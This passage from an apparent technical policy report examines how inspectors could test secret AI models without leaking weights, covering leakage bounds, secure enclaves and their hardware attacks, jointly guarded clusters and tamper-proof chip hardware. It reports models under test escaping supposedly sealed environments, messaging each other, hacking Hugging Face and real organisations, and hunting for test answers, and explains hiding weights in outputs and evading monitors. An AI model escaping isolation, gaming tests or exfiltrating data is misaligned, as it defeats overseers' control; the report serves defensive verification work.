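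| 1,000 full answers | About 2 megabytes | Answers that a trusted machine does not reproduce | Keep answers inside, or replay them before release |
| Power use, with two levels visible each second | 3,600 bits | Swings that a rehearsal did not produce | Steady load and no inspector's meter |
| Finishing time, visible to the second | 11.8 bits | Unusually varied finishing times | Release at a fixed time |
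| Inspectors' memories | A few numbers or one valuable idea | Usually no sign | Covered screens and escorts |

The routes are listed by capacity, and so by how much danger they pose to the weights. A small secret, such as a 128-bit encryption key, could leave by any of them, though the slowest would take several visits.

Having no network link is safest, because both sides can see that there is no cable, but a cluster that also serves customers needs one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, addresses such cases. It would use hardware to cap the speed of outgoing data, so that even an undetected theft would take too long to be useful. At 1,000 bits per second, the invented model would take about 250 years to copy out, but a 128-bit key would take only about an eighth of a second. The draft leaves the speed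 limit open, and the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, proposes purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data travel only one way. A diode could let the inspector's tasks in without letting the weights out. RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the complete arrangement still needs testing. It also says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such sites unsuitable for general use. Those restrictions would matter much less for an inspection lasting a few days.

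### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Two American AI developers discovered in July 2026 that models under test had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, it did, and neither of them knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

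The other case involved more effort by the models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach it indirectly through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the ban on direct access had "proved insufficient". Applying Lampson's transitivity rule would have identified the weakness, which was that the confined programs could call on a service that was neither confined nor trustworthy.

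Models had been using the package service to exchange messages since May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models only on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

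These incidents are evidence about isolation rather than stolen weights, since Anthropic reported that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The figure of six runs in 141,006 counts only the break-ins that the review found, not all the runs with an open connection, so it isn't a failure rate for isolation. Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, but an inspection harness has to work close to the weights, where the same mistake could do the host far more harm.

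The security officer should therefore treat the model under test as a possible source of leaks, even though it belongs to the host. This matters most when the test gives the model tools, such as a command line or a way to install software. A model can cause a leak without planning to betray its owner. OpenAI found that its models were looking for the answers to their test tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other. An inspector who includes a task with a missing file or a broken tool may give the model a reason to search for a way out, so both sides should want proof that every task can be solved with what is in the room.

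The tools should run on a separate computer from the one that stores the weights, and only the model's text should pass between them. The two sides can copy every software package the tests need into the room beforehand, instead of connecting to a service that fetches them. Before anyone loads the weights, they should try to connect to the outside from every machine. Anthropic thinks that careful checks of all the internet paths and live monitoring of the logs would have revealed its problem sooner. OpenAI has since introduced two independent layers of network isolation, one around the test machine and one around the wider cluster. It has also added alarms for unusual volumes of traffic and is building tools to halt a test quickly.

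The inspector benefits from isolation too, because a model with an open connection could carry the sealed tasks out to the host's own network.

### Storage, returned equipment and crash reports

Lampson's first example of a leak was a program with a memory, which collects data and waits for its owner to call it again. Equipment that goes home with the inspectors could leak data in the same way. Besides the obvious disks and memory cards, network adapters and other small components often contain memory chips. The host would probably not notice a copy of the weights on one of these chips.

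The host's best rule is that nothing with memory leaves once it has been near the weights. Wiping the equipment is weaker, because someone then has to prove that the wiping worked. Checking equipment against an exact parts list on arrival and departure would reveal a removed or swapped part, but not data written to a listed part. The rule therefore has to cover the inspector's own laptops and instruments too.

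Crash reports are easier to overlook because people rarely think of them as an output. When software fails, engineers often want a copy of everything in the machine's memory. With the model spread over 16 chips, a copy of one chip's memory would contain a sixteenth of the weights, or about 60 gigabytes. The equipment should instead produce one of a few fixed codes, and the leakage bound should count each code as a possible outcome.

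Logs are harder to handle, because the two companies' experience suggests that someone should watch them during the test, but complete logs would reveal the inspector's sealed tasks to the host and the model's answers to the inspector. A reasonable compromise would be to let the host's monitors see the destination and volume of all traffic in real time, while keeping its content inside the barrier. The monitors would then notice a large transfer or an unexpected connection, but would miss a few bytes hidden in an otherwise normal message.

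### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the equipment releases only a verdict, the model's answers never leave. But a treaty might let inspectors read some of them, and the host's ordinary service sends out answers all day. An attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by replaying answers on a trusted machine.

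A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible token at each position, then using a random number to select one. If the server records the seed for its random numbers, a trusted machine with the same weights can repeat the selection. It should choose the same token as an honest server almost every time. The replay takes less computing time than the original because the trusted machine can check all the positions in one pass, whereas the server had to generate the tokens one by one.

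The match is not perfect, because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of the additions can change with the load on the chips, which alters the last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were branching points of this kind. The trusted machine therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, and flags the implausible ones.

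An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can choose only among the tokens the check would accept. By the leakage bound, a choice among *k* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits, so a position with only one acceptable token carries none. Suppose two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. An answer of 1,000 tokens could then carry at most 20 bits, compared with about 16,600 if the attacker could choose freely from 100,000 tokens at each position.

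Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

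The paper gives the check's false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so it is unclear how often the check would wrongly flag an honest server. If the rate applies to each token, then at 1% a 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average, and at 0.01% about one such answer in twenty would contain a false flag.

*Controlling false alarms.* A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has about a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 250 such answers. But if the security team ignores single flags, a patient attacker can keep flags rare enough to avoid attention. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a way to combine weak evidence from many answers.

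Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight chosen before the monitor sees the answer. With *q* at 0.1 and λ at 2, for example, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If one answer in ten is suspicious, the average factor is exactly 1 and the score has no tendency to grow. If an attack raised the share to three in ten, the score would typically pass 200 after about 35 answers.

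The alarm sounds when a server's score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever getting that high, however long the monitoring lasts. There is at most another 0.5% chance that the estimate of *q* was too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, the model and the servers stay like those in the honest sample from which the monitor learned *q*.

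Counting every mismatch would not work, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The monitor gives more weight to mismatches where the top token had a clear lead, because rounding is unlikely to explain them.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four models, including two from the Qwen family, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. The monitor raised no false alarms. When the attacker did not know the server's seed, the monitor detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. The earlier check missed all of these attacks and flagged almost every honest server. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine flags over time, and the later team had the check raise an alarm at the first token in the most serious category.

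Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor always detected one Qwen model leaking 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but never detected the other leaking 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the invented model would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200, or five long answers. The host should therefore protect the seed as carefully as its encryption keys.

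An inspection produces far fewer answers than a commercial service, so the host can replay all of them instead of a random sample. Nobody needs a quick reply either, so the host can hold each answer until the replay has finished. The replay could also help the inspector, since answers from a substituted model would not match.

However, a replay shows only that the declared model wrote the answer. If someone had trained the model to give away secrets, the trusted machine would produce the same answer and the two would match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case, and they assume that the attacker has no side channels and can't tamper with the logs or the trusted machine. A host that worries about sabotage during training would have to limit how many answers leave, or release none.

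### Finishing times and power

Suppose the test could finish at any point within an hour, and the inspector can see when it finishes to the nearest second. The finishing time then has 3,600 possible values and can carry log₂(3,600), or about 11.8 bits. The verdict is restricted to one bit. Together they have 7,200 possible outcomes, or about 12.8 bits, so a rigged harness could leak a 128-bit key in ten monthly runs, instead of the 128 it would need with the verdict alone.

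The remedy is to release the result at a fixed time, such as one hour after the start. A clock outside the harness's control should trigger the release, and if the test has not finished by then, the equipment should report "no result". The finishing time then reveals nothing beyond the permitted outcomes. For the same reason, Sastre proposed equal measuring times for warheads. A less strict version would release the result at the next ten-minute mark, which leaves six possible times, so the timing could still leak about 2.6 bits.

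A fixed release time helps only if nothing else reveals when the work stopped. Chips draw less power when they are idle, and their fans may slow down. Lampson suggested that the operating system could disguise what a program was doing by generating unnecessary disk activity. The inspection equipment could similarly run dummy calculations on its chips until the release time.

Power use can also carry information out during the test. If an inspector's meter could distinguish two power levels each second, it could collect 3,600 bits in an hour, enough to copy a 128-bit key 28 times. The host can keep such meters out of the room, smooth the supply and hold the load as steady as possible. It can also record the power draw privately and compare it with a rehearsal on a public model. An unexplained pattern would be a reason to stop the test. If the treaty uses electricity readings to monitor the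 site, an hourly average would reveal much less than a reading every second.

### What inspectors remember

An inspector could memorise only a tiny fraction of the weights from a screen, but some secrets are ideas, which are easier to remember. RAND warns that algorithmic insights, the methods that let a developer get more from the same computing power, can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. An inspector who learned why the host arranges its training in an unusual way might save a rival months of work, and the host might never discover the leak.

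Unlike Sastre's imaginary inspector, who lost all memory of the visit, a real one will go home and talk to colleagues who build models. The managed access that Britain and Norway rehearsed, with covers, escorts and numbered notepads, is more useful against this risk than any electronic safeguard. The host's engineers also need to agree beforehand on what they may discuss, since a helpful answer to a technical question could reveal more than the test itself.

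## Running the test inside a secure enclave

The test needs a computer that neither side can spy on or alter. One candidate is a server that can run a program inside a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Many server processors already on sale can do this, and cloud companies rent machines that use them to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. In an AI inspection, the host's weights and the inspector's tasks would both go into the enclave, and only the agreed result would come out.

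Google and several partners tried something close to this in 2026, using one of Google's models and another party's secret test questions. But a trial between cooperating organisations is much easier than an inspection between rival states, and the pilot fell short of its own design in several ways.

### How a chip shows what it is running

When someone sends secrets to another party's computer, the operator might look at the data, or might run a different program from the one agreed and send back a false result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves address both risks.

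At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. An operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

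The software then loads in layers, from the firmware and the operating system up to the test program. Each layer calculates the hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over control. The chip collects these measurements in a report and signs it to produce the attestation.

An operator could save the attestation report from an honest run and present it again later. To prevent this, the outsider first sends a new random number, which the chip must include in the report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The outsider uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that can only end in the enclave the report describes.

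Finally, the outsider compares every measurement with the value expected for the agreed software, and sends the secrets only if all match. In an inspection, the host and the inspector would each make this comparison. The host would then send the weights, the inspector would send the 200 tasks, and the program could check the weights against the host's earlier commitment. The expected values are meaningful only if both sides can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hashes.

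Large models do most of their calculations on chips called GPUs, so the protection has to include them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's version works alongside an Intel processor. The GPU produces its own attestation report. The machine encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys only after the attestation has passed.

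Scher and Thiergart point out that if the host also ran its everyday service inside enclaves, attestation could show that the service used the same code and weights as the test.

### What attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. An enclave could run a program that publishes all the weights and still produce a valid attestation. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed its report. The software therefore has to leave out remote logins, keyboard and screen access, and any outgoing messages that the two sides have not agreed on.

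With the right program, an enclave can act as an information barrier. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before typing in their balances. A program that counted a model's correct answers and reported only whether there were fewer than 40 would work the same way.

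But the millionaires can read their whole program, which is only a few lines long. A developer's inference code, the software that runs its model, may contain trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. Each side would then have to approve code it can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues propose a solution that relies on the fact that any large program consists of small operations, and that the smallest ones, such as adding two tables of numbers, are not secret. Each side submits its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an allow-list. The list can include the arithmetic in public AI libraries such as PyTorch but nothing that opens a network connection. The other side can read the list, so it knows the hidden code has no direct way to send data out.

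This protects well against theft but poorly against cheating. A neural network is made of additions and multiplications, so code limited to those operations can still produce a deliberately bad answer. For example, a host's hidden code could recognise questions about cyberattacks and degrade the model's replies to them. Trask and colleagues write that the arrangement can give each side confidence that the evaluation is truthful as well as private. That claim seems too strong when the inspector can't read the code.

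Hidden scoring code poses the opposite risk, since an inspector could use it to encode secrets in the permitted result. The allow-list would not stop this, because it lets the result leave the enclave. The host would still rely on the leakage bound for protection.

### From five rows of data to a real model

The first trial of this approach took place in 2024 and involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

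A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed the code, which ran on a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The whole process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. The participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

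In the 2026 pilot, both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it has not published. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it second.

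AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in the local context.

The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. The participants used PySyft, OpenMined's software, to upload their files and review each other's code. Under the procedure, code runs only after both sides approve it, and they choose beforehand who receives the result. Whoever launches the enclave gets one extra power, to switch it off. In an inspection, a host that expected to fail could switch it off to avoid a verdict, so the limit on failed runs would have to count these shutdowns.

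Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores or the number of questions, so readers cannot judge the quality of the test. The pilot is still evidence that two organisations can agree to put real secrets into an enclave. Trask and colleagues all come from organisations that took part, so an outside review of the set-up would also be useful.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (proprietary) |
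| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Reserve AILuminate questions, then Singapore's private set |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google, which also owned the model |
| Model code | Architecture fully visible | Partly hidden, and not all of it on an allow-list |

### Where the 2026 pilot departed from its design

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, saying that the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The more candid technical paper lists several protections in its description of the method, then retracts them in its discussion of the pilot.

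One of these is the allow-list, which would have required a version of Gemini's software built only from parts in open-source libraries. The team judged this too much engineering work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or an allow-list restricting it. The model communicated with the rest of the software through connections inside the machine, which should make a leak less likely, but AVERI still had to trust that the unchecked code would not copy its questions.

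The method also calls for every layer of software above the chip's firmware to be reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it and get an identical file. Google publishes the expected measurements for the operating system used. The source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key as an input, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly.

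The most serious gap is in who checks the attestation. The method has each participant check it independently, so that nobody has to trust a central service, but in the pilot Google's own services signed and verified the report that the machine was genuine. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The security argument for enclaves is that a dishonest operator would need the chip maker's help to cheat. Here, Google could in principle have approved a fake machine without help from Intel or Nvidia, although nothing suggests that it did.

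The pilot therefore protected AVERI much better against accidents than against deliberate cheating by Google. Protection against accidents is still valuable. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions, and keeping questions out of ordinary logs stops them from getting into the next training run by accident. But if a state were hiding a dangerous model, any leak of the questions would be deliberate.

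The paper also gives two accounts of what came out of the enclave. In its diagram of the method, only aggregate scores go to the evaluator. In its description of the experiment, AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the questions and the answers, and its staff graded the answers, so they must have seen the answers in full. The enclave kept the weights from AVERI and was meant to keep the questions from Google, but it let AVERI see more than a pass/fail result.

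Google lost little by releasing the answers, since anyone can pay to use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A state with a secret model would lose much more. The hardware doesn't require human graders outside the enclave, so the two sides could have put the grader and the threshold inside and released only the verdict, though they would then have faced all the difficulties of automatic grading.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the machine would halt at once. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of an administrator who changes the code after the chip has signed its report. The chip measures software as it loads, so a later change goes undetected unless something keeps measuring.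 After the break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI, nobody should rely on an automatic halt until someone has built and tested one.

### Models that need more than one chip

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The hypothetical one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of machines as their next milestone.

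Newer hardware already narrows that gap. Asad and Grunseid tested a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs that also encrypts the links between the GPUs. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The invented model would take up 125 gigabytes on each GPU, so a single machine could hold it with room for the test's working data. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid list has 397 billion parameters, so the invented model would still be more than twice the size of anything they ran.

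They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, so the case of models too large for one machine is unresolved. Encryption also hides only the content of the traffic. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model, and listed this as a problem for future research.

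Both pilot reports give the slowdown from using an enclave as less than 5%, but neither measured it. The 2026 paper takes its figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which sells the chips.

Asad and Grunseid provide better evidence because they ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard software without adjustments lost 30% to 40%. Both authors are from Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, seems to have an interest in reporting a low figure, so independent replication would help.

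Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, but each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with 181 commands for each step of the model's output, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single batch, the slowdown shrank to 4%.

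A 40% loss of speed would lengthen a one-hour test to about 100 minutes. Such a loss would be ruinous for a commercial service, but it hardly matters for an inspection as long as the fixed release time allows for it. A harness that trains the model further would lose more speed than one that only queries it. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs, which is also tolerable for a test that lasts a few days.

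A more awkward drawback is that Nvidia's protected mode restricts precise timers and switches off performance-tracing tools, because both could reveal what the GPU is doing. This helps close the timing channels that worry the host, but it also removes tools that engineers would use to find out why a test went wrong. That is another reason to rehearse on a public model with the protection off.

### When the operator is a state

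Enclaves were designed for a customer who distrusts a cloud company. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds if the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip do not work together. They describe this as close to needing no trust at all, which is fair for a customer of a large cloud company, since that company has a reputation to protect. But a state that has the machine in its own building could open it in a laboratory, and three attacks published in 2025 suggest that the laboratory need not be expensive.

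The best-documented attack is TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix. It places a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of machines that were fully up to date and officially trusted.

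According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU system and run AI workloads with no protection, even though the attack doesn't access the GPU's own memory.

The other two attacks also put a device on the memory connection. WireTap, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites, broke the server version of SGX, an older Intel enclave. Battering RAM used a cheap device to make different memory addresses lead to the same data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, lists it in its references.

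If the host has the machine, such an attack harms the inspector. A host with a stolen attestation key could sign a report for an ordinary computer with no enclave. The signature would be genuine and the measurements would match. The inspector's random number would not expose the forgery, because the host could include it in the report. The inspector would then send the 200 tasks to a machine that the host could read, and the host could return any verdict it liked.

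If the machine is in the inspector's country, the inspector could use a forged report to persuade the host to send its weights to an unprotected computer. The inspector would then get the whole model in one transfer, and the one-bit limit on the verdict would not prevent this.

The two sides would need to know where the chip had been since it left the factory, or choose one at random from a supply that neither had been able to tamper with. Looking inside the machine on the day of the inspection would not be enough, because an attacker could have used a device to steal the chip's key and removed the device months earlier. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if it learns of the theft.

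### What the manufacturers have fixed

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes for TEE.fail. The attack exploits their memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text. An observer can tell when a value repeats without being able to read it. Because the encryption is built into the hardware, a complete fix would probably require new chips.

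AMD has added protections against attacks on memory, but only for certain weaknesses, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). One of them, ciphertext hiding, is meant to stop other software from reading the encrypted data in memory. TEE.fail got around it by reading that data from the memory connection instead.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips, a range of server processors from 2021. The attack took control of the chip's security processor and then extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

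This could weaken a safeguard that Trask and colleagues rely on. A chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a verifier can refuse any chip that runs an old version with known faults. Someone who had the seed could presumably calculate the key for the newest version and use it to sign a report from a machine running an older one. The result applies to one range of chips, and the 2026 pilot used an Intel processor. Still, it shows that a rule against physical access would not stop every attack.

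The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most customers, because a cloud company guards its buildings and its staff have little to gain from attaching devices to customers' servers. But an arms control inspection has to assume an opponent with both physical access to the servers and a motive to tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand well-resourced states, and attacks published since then support their warning.

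### Chips that one side made

Even if nobody could open the chip, its manufacturer would still be a risk. The manufacturer puts the secrets into the chip, issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed to outsiders. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the manufacturer for those layers. They add that the firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one of them. But a government that could compel the manufacturer might have it sign special firmware for a single machine.

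Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If the United States inspected a Chinese model on their chips, China would have to consider whether the manufacturer had left a way to read the weights. If China inspected an American model on them, the manufacturer and the host would answer to the same government, so China could trust an attestation little more than the host's own word. If the chips were Chinese, the United States would face both problems instead.

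Running the test on both an American and a Chinese chip would not solve this. A Chinese inspector might believe the result from the Chinese chip, but to get that result, the American host would have to load its weights onto a chip it doesn't trust to protect them. A chip from a third country might suit both, if they could find one powerful enough and agree that neither had influence over its manufacturer.

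Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach, and say that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced. They would like researchers to develop security features with open designs that experts from any country could examine. Someone would then have to scan finished chips to check that they matched the designs, and the makers of leading AI chips would have to adopt the designs. They present all of this as unfinished work.

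Until then, enclaves are better suited to parties that both trust the manufacturer, such as a company and its own country's regulator, or two allied governments. Rival states could still use one as an extra layer of protection on a machine that both guard. The guards would prevent attacks that require opening the case, but they could not protect against a back door already in the chip when it arrived.

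## Running the test in a jointly guarded facility or proving the result cryptographically

Two states that cannot agree on whose chips to trust could use a trusted cluster, a small group of ordinary computers that both sides have examined and physically guard together. Its security does not depend on secrets that a manufacturer burned into a chip. Other proposals would attach new hardware to the host's own chips, or let the host prove its score mathematically without inspection equipment.

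### Two rings of guards

Baker and colleagues divide the guarding between the two sides according to what each fears. The inspector supplies, secures and operates the machines, which gives it grounds to believe the result. The host controls the "outer room" around them. From there it can block cables and radio signals, search people as they leave, watch the operators' screens and limit how much data comes out.

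For the invented one-terabyte model, the inspector might deliver two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The host would carry in the weights on an encrypted drive, and the inspector would bring the 200 sealed tasks. The servers would check both against the hashes the two sides had exchanged, run the test and show a green or red light at the agreed time. The hardware would then stay with the host. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 per H100, so leaving the 16 chips behind would cost the inspector $480,000 per inspection, which a state could afford.

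If the inspectors are in the room to see the light, no electronic message has to leave. A government that wants lasting evidence would prefer a signed verdict. However, several common signature methods mix a new random number into each signature, and a rigged server could choose that number to smuggle out an encryption key. The two sides should therefore use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

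This arrangement requires the host to put its weights in a rival's machine, and one failure in the outer room could leak all of them. Baker and colleagues point out that a host already faces some risk, such as a bribed guard, when it stores secrets in its own data centres. That is only partly reassuring, because those data centres don't normally contain computers supplied by a rival.

Choosing which chips to use is also a problem. If the inspector brings chips from suppliers it trusts, the host has to convert its software to run on them, and the converted model may round numbers differently. If the inspector uses the same type of chip as the host, those chips may contain a back door. Baker and colleagues suggest running compatible tests on several kinds of hardware and checking whether the results disagree. An expert they interviewed warned against simulating the host's chips in software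 except on a very small scale, because it would cost around 10,000 times as much.

Guards would also make it safer to run the test on two computers, one from each state, since they could try to stop either machine from sending out the other side's secrets. If the verdicts differed, a third computer from a neutral country could repeat the test.

A trusted cluster could also allow some of the judgement that a fixed test program lacks. Baker and colleagues consider having human auditors, perhaps physically isolated, or AI auditors design new tests as results come in. An AI auditor would resemble the evaluations bot that Scher and Thiergart proposed, and the host could erase the auditor's memory afterwards.

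After the inspection, the inspector could pick answers at random from the host's public service and have the same machines rerun them with the tested weights. If 1% of the answers came from some other model, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many answers the service produces.

All of this is still a design. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the infrastructure still to be built. The exercises by Britain and Norway provide some evidence about escorts, searches and seals, but none involved a computer holding a secret model.

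### Where to put the building

A host would prefer the cluster on its own territory, where the weights never cross a border and its own guards know the building. But the inspector would then work in a building whose walls and power supply the host controls. The Norwegian inspectors faced the same difficulty at the British site in 2010.

Holding the test in a third country would give neither side that advantage. But the host would have to send its weights abroad and run its outer room on foreign territory, and the third country's intelligence services might want a copy of the weights.

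An international body could provide the inspectors, the building or both. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to believe more readily that a third party is acting in good faith and not trying to steal information. They warn that such a body may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence agencies that help major states catch cheats. As a compromise, a national inspectorate could hire citizens of other countries for some of the work.

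A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, illustrates the international option. Under Article XIII, as published on the website If Anyone Builds It, officials of a new agency would test models at the agency's own facilities or at computing clusters it monitors. The agency could tell governments which tests it had run and summarise the results. Governments would not get access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed.

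The same article lets the agency share detailed information with governments or the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. This exception removes the fixed limit on output that makes an information barrier work, so no host could calculate the most that could leak.

In a related MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their agreement would allow up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The invented model fits on 13 H100s, so a host could legally keep a copy running at an unmonitored site.

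For rivals, the most realistic place to run the test seems to be the host's own territory, because the host cannot undo a leak of its weights, while an inspector who doubts the verdict can ask for another test.

### Hardware attached to the host's chips

Hardware fixed to the host's own chips could keep checking for years, whereas a visiting cluster tests one copy of a model on one occasion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a FlexHEG, which would seal an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read everything going in and out, and it would encrypt and sign the results. If someone tampered with the case, the device would wipe its secrets, including the signing key, and could also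 ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

For an evaluation, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that a particular model had solved fewer than 40 tasks, without revealing its answers. An enclave can provide a similar statement, but FlexHEG's designers want the whole design to be open to inspection and strong enough to resist a hostile state. The guarantee processor could also enforce a limit, for example by testing a model regularly during training and stopping the run if the score got too high.

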